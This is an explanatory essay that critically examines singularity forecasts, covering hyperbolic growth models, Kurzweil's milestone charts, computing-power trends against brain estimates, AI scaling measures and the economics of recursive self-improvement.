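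The economist Javier Birchenall reviewed the episode in *Science* in 2026. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), he says the hyperbolic growth model outperformed conventional projections in the 1960s and 1970s, which were repeatedly too low. He thinks von Foerster was wrong to treat the conditions of his own time as permanent. Birchenall notes that an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the Neolithic, when farming began, would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Alto Adige's *Un flop la stima del 1960 sulla crescita record della popolazione* reports that he recommends the same caution about forecasts of ever-faster progress in AI.

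In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko examined population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that population at first grew exponentially, doubling roughly every 2,100 years. Growth then gradually sped up and became hyperbolic only around 1700, following a curve that reaches infinity in 2030. If that is right, the hyperbolic trend covers less than three centuries rather than all of history. Others trace it back a million years or more, but estimates of ancient populations are too rough to show who is right.

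### Technology and economic output

Von Foerster's formula describes people, while a technological singularity concerns what they can do. The economist Michael Kremer connected the two in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). His model has three parts:

- Output depends on the level of technology, A, and on the number of people, p, who work a fixed amount of land. It equals A·p^α, where α is between 0 and 1, because extra people on the same land add less and less.
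- Whenever income per person exceeds what people need to survive, the population grows until income is back at that level. Population is therefore proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is two thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology feeds about 3 percent more people.
- Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use the invention. Technology therefore improves at a percentage rate proportional to population, g·p, where g is a constant.

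Together these give a population growth rate of g·p/(1−α), so doubling the population doubles its growth rate. This is hyperbolic growth with e = 1, almost exactly von Foerster's result.

Kremer used a natural experiment to test the idea. When the last ice age ended, rising seas split the world's people into groups that had little or no contact for thousands of years. If the model is right, regions with more people should have made more technological progress. By about 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa together were the most advanced and densely populated region, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. The population of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out.

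The order matches what the model implies, but five regions are a small sample, and they differed in many ways besides population. Eurasia, for example, had far more plants and animals that people could domesticate. Kremer did not expect population to reach infinity. In a fuller version of the model, population growth slows because people who become rich enough have fewer children.

The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) instead fits two million years of world output with a series of exponentials, each much faster than the one before. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years in the hunting era, every 900 years in the farming era, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Output grew a few hundredfold in each of the first two eras before the next took over.

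If another change raised the growth rate a hundredfold, the economy would double about every 55 days. This would be a singularity in the everyday sense, though output would not reach infinity at a fixed date. Hanson thought such a change could come within a century, but he rightly considered the evidence weak, since it consists of two earlier transitions.

Roodman's 2020 model again uses a single curve, but it adds random movements in output to the growth rule and so produces a range of possible futures. When the model is fitted to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, the median date for infinity is 2047, meaning that half of the simulated futures starting from 2019 reach infinity by then.

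Roodman cautions that the earliest output figures are little more than population estimates multiplied by a guess at income. He also notes that the model treats shocks in one period as independent of those in the next, whereas real booms and slumps tend to persist, and that it underpredicts growth during the Industrial Revolution and overpredicts it in recent decades.

The slow decades matter most for the forecast because each decade of steady growth forces anyone who still believes in the curve to move its end date further into the future. Korotayev reports that his group obtained an end date of 2005 from a newer series of world output, the same year Rein Taagepera had calculated in 1976 from the figures then available. That date has also passed. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen extrapolates a hyperbolic model of innovation to about 2040.

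### Restoring the loop with artificial researchers

In 2019 the writer Scott Alexander, drawing on a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, offered an explanation for why economic growth stopped accelerating. For most of history, more output meant more food, which meant more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Around 1960 the world economy's doubling time stopped shrinking. Population growth peaked at about the same time, and Alexander thinks the two are connected.

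He describes two ways the loop weakened. Even with unlimited food, people can have children only so fast, so once output grew faster than the population could, it made people richer instead of more numerous. Later, richer people chose to have fewer children than they could feed. Societies spent the additional output on machines such as tractors, which can replace farm workers but cannot invent anything.

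On this account, total output stayed roughly on its earlier growth curve through the Industrial Revolution, and the main change was that growth now raised incomes instead of population. Alexander concedes that this depends on judging heavily transformed graphs by eye. British data, for example, fit a hyperbola only between about 1650 and 1850.

AI could restore this feedback loop, because a society can spend its output on computers, which could run artificial researchers. The loop would work even if these researchers were not much more intelligent than people, because a richer society could afford more of them, just as a better-fed society once had more children.

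A simplified equation shows why this matters:

dA/dt = g·R·A

A is again the level of technology, and R is the number of researchers. If R is fixed, technology grows exponentially. If output rises in proportion to A, and society spends a constant share of it on artificial researchers at a fixed price, R also rises in proportion to A. The right-hand side is then proportional to A², and growth is hyperbolic.

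The equation leaves out the possibility that discoveries become harder to make. Suppose that when technology is ten times better, the next 1 percent improvement takes ten times as much research. The tenfold increase in researchers then only keeps pace with the difficulty, and growth stays exponential. Growth accelerates only if difficulty rises more slowly than the number of researchers. Alexander recognises this problem, because a growing share of people have gone into research without growth speeding up.

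This is a better argument than extending the historical curve, because it explains what drove the acceleration and why it ended. If Alexander and Christiano are right, past growth alone is no reason to expect a singularity in 2026, 2047 or any other year. Whether one happens depends on whether AI can do research well enough to replace the missing people. Even then, Alexander expects something else to limit growth eventually, though possibly only after the world has become very strange.

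### Charts of historical milestones

Kurzweil's case that change has always accelerated relies partly on lists of great events. In *The Singularity Is Near* he plots how long ago each event happened against how much time passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the events lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

One of Kurzweil's charts uses a list of 27 milestones that Modis compiled. Counting back from 2000, they include the formation of the Milky Way 10 billion years ago, the origin of life 4 billion years ago, agriculture 11,000 years ago, and the internet and the human genome 5 years ago. Kurzweil calls the acceleration exponential, but Korotayev shows that it is hyperbolic and that Kurzweil overlooked an end date in his chart.

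Korotayev converts each gap into a rate, so that a gap of 100 years becomes one hundredth of a milestone per year. The best fit for Modis's list is:

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

At any date, the wait for the next milestone is therefore about half the remaining time. Milestones came about once a millennium in 29 CE and about once a century in 1829. The formula accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation in the rates.

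Korotayev repeated the exercise with a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions" by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. Panov and Modis did not know of each other's work and used entirely different sources. Only one milestone has more or less the same name and date on both lists, yet the formula for Panov's list is almost the same, with an end date of 2027. Korotayev had long distrusted such lists because of how their authors chose, described and dated the events, but this agreement persuaded him to take them seriously.

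Korotayev nevertheless does not expect an explosion. World population followed the same kind of curve, with almost the same end date, and began to level off decades before reaching it. He thinks the acceleration of technology and society has likewise begun to fade, and that the end date marks a change from speeding up to slowing down.

The biologist PZ Myers objects that Kurzweil's early events are arbitrary. Modis's list shows how much room there is for choice. Its entry for 50 years ago combines the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik. Counting these as six milestones would give a far higher rate of change for the mid-twentieth century, and counting the first mammals, birds and dinosaurs separately would raise the rate for 210 million years ago.

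Such choices look unimportant on the log-log plot because its scales run from a few years to 10 billion, so doubling a gap moves a point only slightly. The two axes are also linked, because the gap after an event cannot be longer than the time since that event. On Modis's list, every gap is between a third and nine tenths of the event's age. If each gap were instead a random fraction of the age, a straight line would still usually account for more than 95 percent of the variation on the plot. An almost perfect fit is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems.

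Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, objected that Kurzweil's line leads to the present whenever someone draws the chart, because the horizontal axis measures time before the present. A person in an earlier century who listed the great events then known would also have found them becoming more frequent towards their own time. Panov's result fits this objection well. He first presented his list in 2003 and calculated that the singularity would come in 2004. Korotayev got 2027 from essentially the same events by a different method.

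The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that the crowding might only reflect how people remember the past. In his own list, the gaps between events shrink towards zero within a few decades. We recall last year in detail, last century in outline and the distant past through a handful of events. If people remember about as much from each tenfold stretch of the past, their lists will produce a hyperbola even if the real pace of change never varied.

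Kurzweil answered the charge that he had chosen events arbitrarily by plotting 15 lists from other sources, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. All show roughly the same acceleration, which makes it unlikely that he, or any one author, picked events to produce the line.

The 15 lists are not independent, however. They include Modis's work, and Korotayev records that Modis drew on the same encyclopaedia, the same museum and Sagan. More importantly, people living in recent times compiled all the lists, so they could all share the bias that Schmidhuber describes, and adding more such lists cannot remove it. A better test would use a measure that does not depend on judgements of importance, such as output per person, which has not accelerated since the mid-twentieth century.

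## Growth in computing power and the comparison with the brain

Computing power is easier to measure than the importance of historical events. Engineers can count how many calculations a machine performs each second and divide by its price. Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil all based their dates on trends of this kind, and their reasoning has five steps:

1. The amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys, called price-performance, grows exponentially.
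2. The human brain performs an amount of computation that people can estimate.
3. Machines will therefore match the brain by a date that anyone can calculate.
4. Once they match it, human-level intelligence is achievable.
5. Computing power keeps growing afterwards, so machines pull far ahead of people.

The third step is arithmetic, so it holds if the first two do. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil claims that the exponential trend proves the singularity is inevitable. A hardware trend alone cannot prove this, because the argument also depends on neuroscience and software.

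### From Moore's chips to Kurzweil's law

Gordon Moore's original observation was about the cost of each component on a chip. Adding components spreads the cost of packaging over more of them, but it also makes a defect that ruins the whole chip more likely. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some intermediate number. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put that number at 50 and reported that it had roughly doubled every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975. He was less certain about the longer term but saw no reason for the rate to change much within ten years.

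In 1975, when Moore slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years, his newer data included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips. The Computer History Museum calls the forecast a self-fulfilling prophecy that came to drive the industry. If that is the main explanation for the trend, the trend depends on what companies are willing to pay and could end for commercial reasons before it reaches a physical limit.

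Kurzweil thinks the trend has a deeper cause, because it began before the chip was invented. Moravec had already charted the price of computation back to mechanical calculators in *Mind Children* (1988). In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 famous machines from across the twentieth century. He found that this figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. An industry target cannot explain the early part of this record, because Moore's law did not yet exist.

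Kurzweil's own explanation is the law of accelerating returns. Each stage of a technology provides the tools for building the next, so progress is exponential. As the technology becomes more useful, people invest more in it, and the growth rate rises too. He applies the law to biological evolution as well as technology, and he calculates that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

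Nobody can check that last figure, because progress as a whole has no unit. Price-performance can be measured, but the evidence supports Kurzweil only in part. His sample consists of famous machines, some of which became famous because they were unusually powerful. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) confirms a gain of at least 1.7 trillionfold since people calculated by hand, but it reports a major break in the trend around the Second World War.

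The growth rate has not kept rising either. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, examined 470 graphics processors, the chips that most AI systems run on, and found that price-performance doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate it grows 16-fold in a decade, compared with 1,024-fold if it doubled every year. Computing still becomes exponentially cheaper, but more slowly than Kurzweil's law implies.

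### The end of rising clock speeds

In 2001 Kurzweil counted two gains every two years. Chips held twice as many transistors, and their circuits ran twice as fast because electrons had less distance to travel, so computing power quadrupled. Within a few years, growth in clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, had almost stopped.

The reason is heat. A chip's power consumption is proportional to C·V²·f, where C is the capacitance (how much charge a circuit needs to reach a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink every part of a chip by 30 percent. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, capacitance falls by 30 percent, the voltage can fall by 30 percent, and the clock can run about 40 percent faster. Each transistor then uses half as much power, so the chip gets no hotter.

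Moore relied on this effect in 1965 when he dismissed the fear that dense chips would overheat. But the effect requires voltage to keep falling, and transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when switched off. Horowitz (2014) explains that rising leakage slowed the fall in voltage in the early 2000s, just as processors reached about 100 watts, the most that a cheap and reasonably quiet fan could cool. If the voltage stays fixed, each transistor uses as much power as before after the same 30 percent shrink, and the chip produces twice as much heat. Manufacturers therefore stopped raising clock speeds and put several processors on each chip.

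According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), the performance of a single processor grew about a hundredfold per decade until 2004 and has since grown only about twofold per decade. Extending the old trend from 2004 would have overestimated performance in 2014 by a factor of 50. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* reports past predictions of roughly 30 gigahertz (30 billion steps a second) for 2010. It compares a 2004 Pentium 4 with a much later processor that had 11 times as many transistors but ran only slightly faster, at 4.4 gigahertz.

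When clock speeds stopped rising, transistor counts kept growing, so further progress had to come from doing many calculations at once. This helps neural networks a great deal, because most of their work consists of multiplications that can be done at the same time, but it does little for programs whose steps have to happen in order. The brain also works in parallel, with neurons that are extremely slow by electronic standards. The end of rising clock speeds therefore weakened the comparison with the brain less than it weakened most other expectations about computers.

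### One technology after another

Clock speed behaved as the S-curve objection predicts, with rapid growth followed by a plateau. Kurzweil replies that new technologies replace exhausted ones, and he lists five so far: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. By his account, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. In *The future of accelerating intelligence*, Kurzweil (2002) predicted that three-dimensional chips would come next.

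Computing power kept growing after clock speeds stalled, which counts in Kurzweil's favour. But the growth still relied on silicon integrated circuits. Engineers designed chips specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks and placed stacks of memory beside the processors. This stacking is only a small step towards the three-dimensional computing that Kurzweil had in mind.

Some of the gains also came from using numbers with fewer digits, which lets chips perform more calculations. AI developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit ones. This source of gains will run out, because the length can be halved only three more times, from 8 bits to a single bit.

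Computing has successfully moved from one technology to the next only four times, which does not guarantee that another will be ready on time. Kurzweil's reply shows that computing can keep growing after Moore's law ends, but not that it will grow at the same rate. Since 2001, price-performance has grown more slowly.

### Cheaper computing and larger budgets

The charts of Moravec and Kurzweil show how much computing power a fixed sum buys, but AI companies have increased their spending. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in the field, found that the training compute of the largest models grew 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Cheaper chips account for only a small part of this growth.

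Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on 500 supercomputers and calculated growth rates from the 57 that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they began operating. The rates in the table are theirs, except the one for performance per dollar, which is derived by dividing performance by cost.

| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | Growth per year | Time to double | If the trend continues to June 2030 |
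|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 2 × 10^22 operations a second |
| Number of chips | 1.6-fold | 18 months | 2 million |
| Performance per chip | 1.6-fold | 18 months | – |
| Hardware cost | 1.9-fold | 13 months | $200 billion |
| Power requirement | 2.0-fold | 12 months | 9 gigawatts |
| Performance per dollar | 1.3-fold | 30 months | – |

So the owners of these machines got about 30 percent more performance per dollar each year. That is a doubling every 30 months, which agrees with the trend for graphics processors. The rest of the growth, about 70 percent when measured in doublings, came from larger budgets.

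Comparing the leading machines of 2019 and 2025 suggests even less progress in performance per dollar. Summit, the leader in 2019, cost about $200 million. Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus, the leader in March 2025, for about $7 billion. Colossus was 57 times as powerful as Summit but cost 35 times as much, so performance per dollar improved by only about 60 percent. This comparison is less reliable than the trend, however, because the cost estimates could be wrong by a factor of three and public laboratories such as Summit's owner often get discounts.

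Training compute has grown faster than the power of the machines because developers also run them for longer. Companies' machines became about three times as powerful each year, including the gain from switching to shorter number formats, while the largest training runs became 1.4 times as long. Multiplying the two rates gives the 4.2-fold annual growth that Epoch found.

Pilz and colleagues expect electricity to be the main constraint on this growth. A machine that needs 9 gigawatts would use the output of nine nuclear reactors, and no existing industrial site needs that much. So far the trend has held. They extrapolated a power need of about 600 megawatts for June 2026, and in September 2026 Epoch put the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. Companies can also divide a training run between several sites, as Google DeepMind and OpenAI reportedly did for Gemini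 1.0 and GPT-4.5.

Chips look less likely to run short. Two million of them would be 1 to 27 percent of the world's AI chip production in 2030, depending on how fast production grows. Longer training runs would help only to a limited extent. If they kept getting longer at the same rate, the largest would take 16 months by 2030, which is probably too long to be worthwhile.

Spending on the leading machine cannot keep growing at its present rate. If the cost continued to rise 1.9-fold a year, a single machine would cost more than the world's present annual output by around 2040, before Kurzweil's date for the singularity. If its power requirement also kept growing at the present rate, it would exceed all the electricity the world now generates by about the same time. Investors may stop funding larger machines much earlier if AI does not earn enough to justify the expense.

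If budgets stopped growing and performance per dollar kept improving at its present rate, a tenfold increase in performance would take more than eight years instead of two and a half. Computing would still become exponentially cheaper, so the first step of the argument would remain true, but the growth that produced today's AI systems would be much slower.

Physics sets a more distant limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Colossus uses about 500 million times as much energy for each 16-bit operation, but an operation erases many bits, so the real margin is smaller. If each operation erased a thousand bits, and energy efficiency kept improving by 34 percent a year, as it did between 2019 and 2025, computers would reach the limit in about 45 years. Landauer's principle therefore does not rule out Kurzweil's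 dates, but silicon transistors will probably reach their own limits much sooner.

### How much computation a brain performs

The brain does not perform arithmetic the way a computer does, so scientists cannot directly measure its computing power. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) instead asks how many operations per second would be enough for a computer with the right software to do every mental task that a brain can do. An operation here means adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two numbers. The answer need not be the minimum, because a cleverly designed machine might need far fewer operations.

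Researchers usually estimate the brain's computing power by counting signals. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, which send one another brief electrical pulses through connections called synapses. Researchers multiply the number of synapses by the average number of pulses a second and count each arriving pulse as one operation, or a few. In 1989, Ralph Merkle assumed 10^15 synapses and 10 pulses a second, which gives 10^16 signals a second. In 2017, Max Tegmark assumed 10^11 neurons, 10^4 connections per neuron and about one pulse a second, which gives 10^15.

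Carlsmith lists about ten estimates of this type, ranging from 10^12 to 10^17. Their agreement proves little, because they share the same assumption and differ mainly in the numbers of synapses and pulses. If more happens inside a neuron than this method counts, they are all too low. In 2005, Kurzweil allowed for this by assuming a thousand calculations per pulse, which raised his upper estimate to 10^19. Paul Thagard arrived at 10^21 by treating the brain's proteins as processors.

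Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power by comparing the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, with robot vision programs. The retina, a relatively well understood part of the brain, detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching all of it would take about 10^14 instructions a second.

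This calculation assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computation per cubic centimetre as the retina, which nobody has shown. More recent neural-network models of individual retinal cells suggest a higher figure, but Carlsmith considers them weak evidence.

The brain's energy use suggests an upper limit on the computing power needed to match it. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which by Landauer's principle is enough to erase at most roughly 10^22 bits a second. Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive but thinks matching the brain is unlikely to require more than 10^22 operations a second. A simulation that reproduced the brain's physical details could still need far more. The neuroscientist Henry Markram estimated that simulating every molecule in real time would take 4 × 10^29 operations a second.

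Carlsmith judges that 10^15 operations a second is more likely than not to be enough for the task, and he puts the chance that it requires more than 10^21 at less than 10 percent. He warns that the experts he interviewed may have leaned towards low figures and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. Neuroscientists have had a map of the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody has yet built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one across a wide range of situations.

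Simulating a brain requires memory as well as computing operations. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated one, he could not store the strengths of all its synapses, because storing them would have taken 10,000 terabytes. His program instead had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

### What each factor of ten does to the date

Exponential growth turns even these large disagreements into modest delays. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or five years at 18 months per doubling. The table shows how far each estimate moves the date compared with Carlsmith's 10^15, and what the hardware would cost at the price xAI paid for Colossus, about $35 per trillion operations a second.

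| Basis of the estimate | Operations a second | Change in date | Cost at Colossus's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, scaled up (Moravec) | 10^14 | 5 years earlier | $3,500 |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10^15 | – | $35,000 |
| 10^14 connections, 200 calculations a second each (Kurzweil, 1999) | 2 × 10^16 | 6.5 years later | $700,000 |
| A thousand calculations per pulse (Kurzweil, 2005) | 10^19 | 20 years later | $350 million |
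| Proteins as processors (Thagard) | 10^21 | 30 years later | $35 billion |

In August 1992, the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Vinge reports that the participants disagreed about how far computers were behind the brain. Most agreed with Moravec that hardware would catch up in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest machines were already within three orders of magnitude of the brain. Another minority thought the gap could be as large as ten orders of magnitude, because a single neuron might do so much computation.

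If computing power grows tenfold every five years, a gap of three orders of magnitude closes in 2007 and a gap of ten in 2042. The majority's estimate of ten to forty years corresponds to a gap of two to eight orders of magnitude, and Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 to a gap of about two and a half to seven and a half. He acknowledged that hardware might stop improving before it closed a gap of ten.

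The date at which computers match the brain's computing power depends as much on the doubling time as on the size of the gap. If computing power doubles every two and a half years, as the price-performance of graphics processors did, each tenfold increase takes more than eight years. A gap of three orders of magnitude then closes in 2017, and a gap of ten orders of magnitude closes in 2075.

The computing power of the largest machines has grown faster than either rate. In the early 1990s they performed around 10^11 operations a second, so one minority in effect put the brain at 10^14 or less and the other at up to 10^21. Colossus reached 2 × 10^20 in March 2025, and the trend that Pilz and colleagues measured reaches 10^21 in June 2027, fifteen years before 2042. Part of the increase came from cheaper computing, but owners also spent far more on each machine, and the newer figures count operations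 on shorter numbers.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) also predicted that hardware equal to the brain would be available in cheap machines in the 2020s. By his estimate of 10^14, he was about right, since a graphics processor with that performance cost roughly $10,000 in 2020. By Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10^16, such a machine was still far from cheap in 2025.

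### Enough hardware does not mean enough software

The fourth step is the claim that human-level intelligence is achievable once the hardware is powerful enough. This is probably true in the weak sense that some program would presumably achieve it on such hardware, but someone still has to find that program. In 2020 Carlsmith noted that existing computers already met the estimates he found most plausible for the computing power needed to match the brain. One of these computers, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, performed 4 × 10^17 operations a second. Yet no AI system of that year came close to matching people across the full range of mental tasks.

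Vinge expected a delay because he thought writing the software would involve many false starts. The first self-aware machines would therefore run on hardware substantially more powerful than a brain. Moravec was more optimistic. He argued that AI performance had improved at the same pace as researchers' access to faster machines, and that computing power was therefore what limited progress.

Machine learning gives considerable support to Moravec's view, because developers now use computation to produce software that they would not know how to write. But training a system takes far more computation than using it, so a forecast that compares a computer's speed with a brain's leaves out the computation needed for training. According to Carlsmith, the image-recognition network ResNet-152 takes about 10^10 operations to classify a picture and took about 10^19 to train.

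One can account for learning by counting the operations a brain performs while it grows up. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, a hundred-day training run on Colossus, at the 40 percent of peak performance that Pilz and colleagues assume, performs about as many operations as 700 brains do in their first thirty years. If computation during learning were all that mattered, AI developers would have reached human level well before they built a machine of that size. Either brains learn much more efficiently than today's AI methods do, or evolution did much of the learning in advance, or 10^15 is too low.

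### What more computing has bought

Developers kept building larger machines because the results improved predictably. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and measured how badly each predicted the next word of a text. When developers choose the best model size for the training compute C, this error, called the loss, is proportional to 1/C^0.05. Ten times as much compute therefore reduces the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes a millionfold increase in compute. At 4.2-fold growth a year, that increase would take almost ten years.

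The law explains why steady progress has required exponential growth in computing. It cannot hold forever, because nobody can predict text perfectly, so the loss has to level off above zero. It also does not predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do. A slightly better prediction of the next word may make no practical difference, or it may allow a model to solve a problem that earlier ones could not.

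Better methods have reduced the amount of computation needed for a given result. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At that rate, the same result would take less than a hundredth as much compute in five years. Such improvements could bring human-level AI earlier than a forecast based on hardware alone, but they could also end sooner than the hardware trend if research becomes harder.

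METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by its 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute later calculated a doubling time of about four months, using an 80 percent success rate instead of 50 percent.

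The 89-day and four-month figures are shorter than the doubling time of training compute, which is just under six months. Larger training runs are unlikely to be the only cause, but the comparison does not show how much each cause contributes, because the two scales have no natural relation.

The measure has several weaknesses. METR's tasks mostly involve software and have results that are easy to check, unlike much of people's work. A success rate of 50 percent would be unacceptable in most jobs. In March 2026 METR corrected an error that had inflated recent models' values by up to a quarter. In May it gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, but it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

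Epoch's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single score, so it does not depend on one set of tasks. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and since September 2024 it has increased by about 14 points a year. Because the points have no meaning outside the index, this steady gain from exponentially growing inputs does not show that ability itself grows at a constant rate. No score on the index corresponds to human-level intelligence.

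Both measures support the claim that more computing helps developers build more capable machines, which is the part of the fourth step that Moravec emphasised. They do not support the claim that machines become as intelligent as people when their hardware matches a brain, since the leading systems passed most estimates of the brain's computing power without any visible jump at that point. For the fifth step, the measures show that progress continued through September 2026, while spending on the largest machines roughly doubled every year.

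## Whether technological progress speeds itself up

The intelligence explosion that Good described requires progress to raise its own growth rate. Computing power could double every year for a century without causing one, because its growth rate would stay the same.

AI companies spend more every year, so faster progress in AI would not by itself show that the progress is speeding itself up. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress even if the number of human researchers, the training compute and all other outside inputs stay the same.

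### The research equation

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = c·A^p·L^q

A is the level of technology, L is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent q measures how much extra effort helps. If q = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and q is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent p measures how existing technology affects further progress. Past discoveries can supply better tools, which raises p, or use up the easy ideas, which lowers it.

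If the research workforce L is constant and p is below 1, technology's percentage growth rate falls as technology advances. People have avoided this by training more researchers. When L grows at a steady rate n, technology eventually grows exponentially at the rate n·q/(1 − p), but only as long as L keeps growing.

Artificial researchers would change this. Suppose A is the efficiency of AI software, and programs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, so L is proportional to A. The equation becomes:

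dA/dt = k·A^(p+q)

This is the earlier growth rule for exponential and hyperbolic curves, with e = p + q − 1, so growth is hyperbolic if p + q is above 1, exponential if it equals 1, and slower than exponential if it is below 1.

In the table, A starts at 1 and initially grows at 50 percent a year. The parameter p is 0.5 in all three columns, and q is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

| Years | p + q = 0.8 | p + q = 1 | p + q = 1.2 |
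|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 32 |
| 9 | 24.8 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 32 | 148 | no value |
| 20 | 243 | 22,026 | no value |

With p + q = 1.2, A equals 1/(1 − t/10)^5, which grows without limit as t approaches ten years. With p + q = 0.8, A equals (1 + t/10)^5. After one year, the two cases differ by only about 5 percent. By year 10, the growth rate in the second case has halved, but technology has still improved 32-fold, so a feedback loop too weak to run away can still cause very rapid change for years.

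This assumes that programs do all the research. Suppose instead that research also needs people, whose number is fixed, and that doubling the number of programs therefore raises research effort by only 41 percent. L is then proportional to the square root of A. In the right-hand column, p + q = 1.2 becomes p + q/2 = 0.85, so growth slows down instead of running away.

### Why ideas get harder to find

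Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that a "complexity brake" slows science. The more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to learn more, and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves concluded that our understanding of intelligence does not grow exponentially just because hardware does.

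Kurzweil replied that the brain's complexity has a limit, because the genome that specifies its design can be compressed to about 50 million bytes. This is a weak answer, since a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand. A better answer is that developers can train a neural network without understanding how the brain works, or even how the finished network works. But the brake could still apply to research on training methods.

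The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues measured this effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the United States as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s without making productivity grow faster. Cunningham and colleagues infer from this work that p is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

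This is strong evidence against runaway growth with a fixed number of researchers. It is much weaker evidence against runaway growth with artificial researchers, because that depends on whether p + q exceeds 1. When p is below 1, p + q exceeds 1 exactly when q/(1 − p) does. Cunningham and colleagues call this ratio the return to research. In steady growth, it is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort.

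Bloom's figures imply very different returns in different fields. Chip density grew about 35 percent a year while research effort grew about 7 percent, so the return was about 5. If chips could do all the work of designing better chips, this return would be far above the threshold, even though each improvement took more effort than the one before. For the American economy as a whole, the return was only about a third.

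### Returns to research on AI software

The think tank Forethought has estimated the return for AI software. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating if AI systems could do every part of AI research but their hardware never improved.

Eth and Davidson first estimate how fast software improves. For training, they start from the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues found. The cost of running a language model has halved about every four months, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They choose six months as a compromise, then compare this rate with growth in the number of AI researchers. They conclude that software probably improves faster than research effort grows, which puts the return above 1.

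In a companion study, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the return, with a median of 1.2. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same time.

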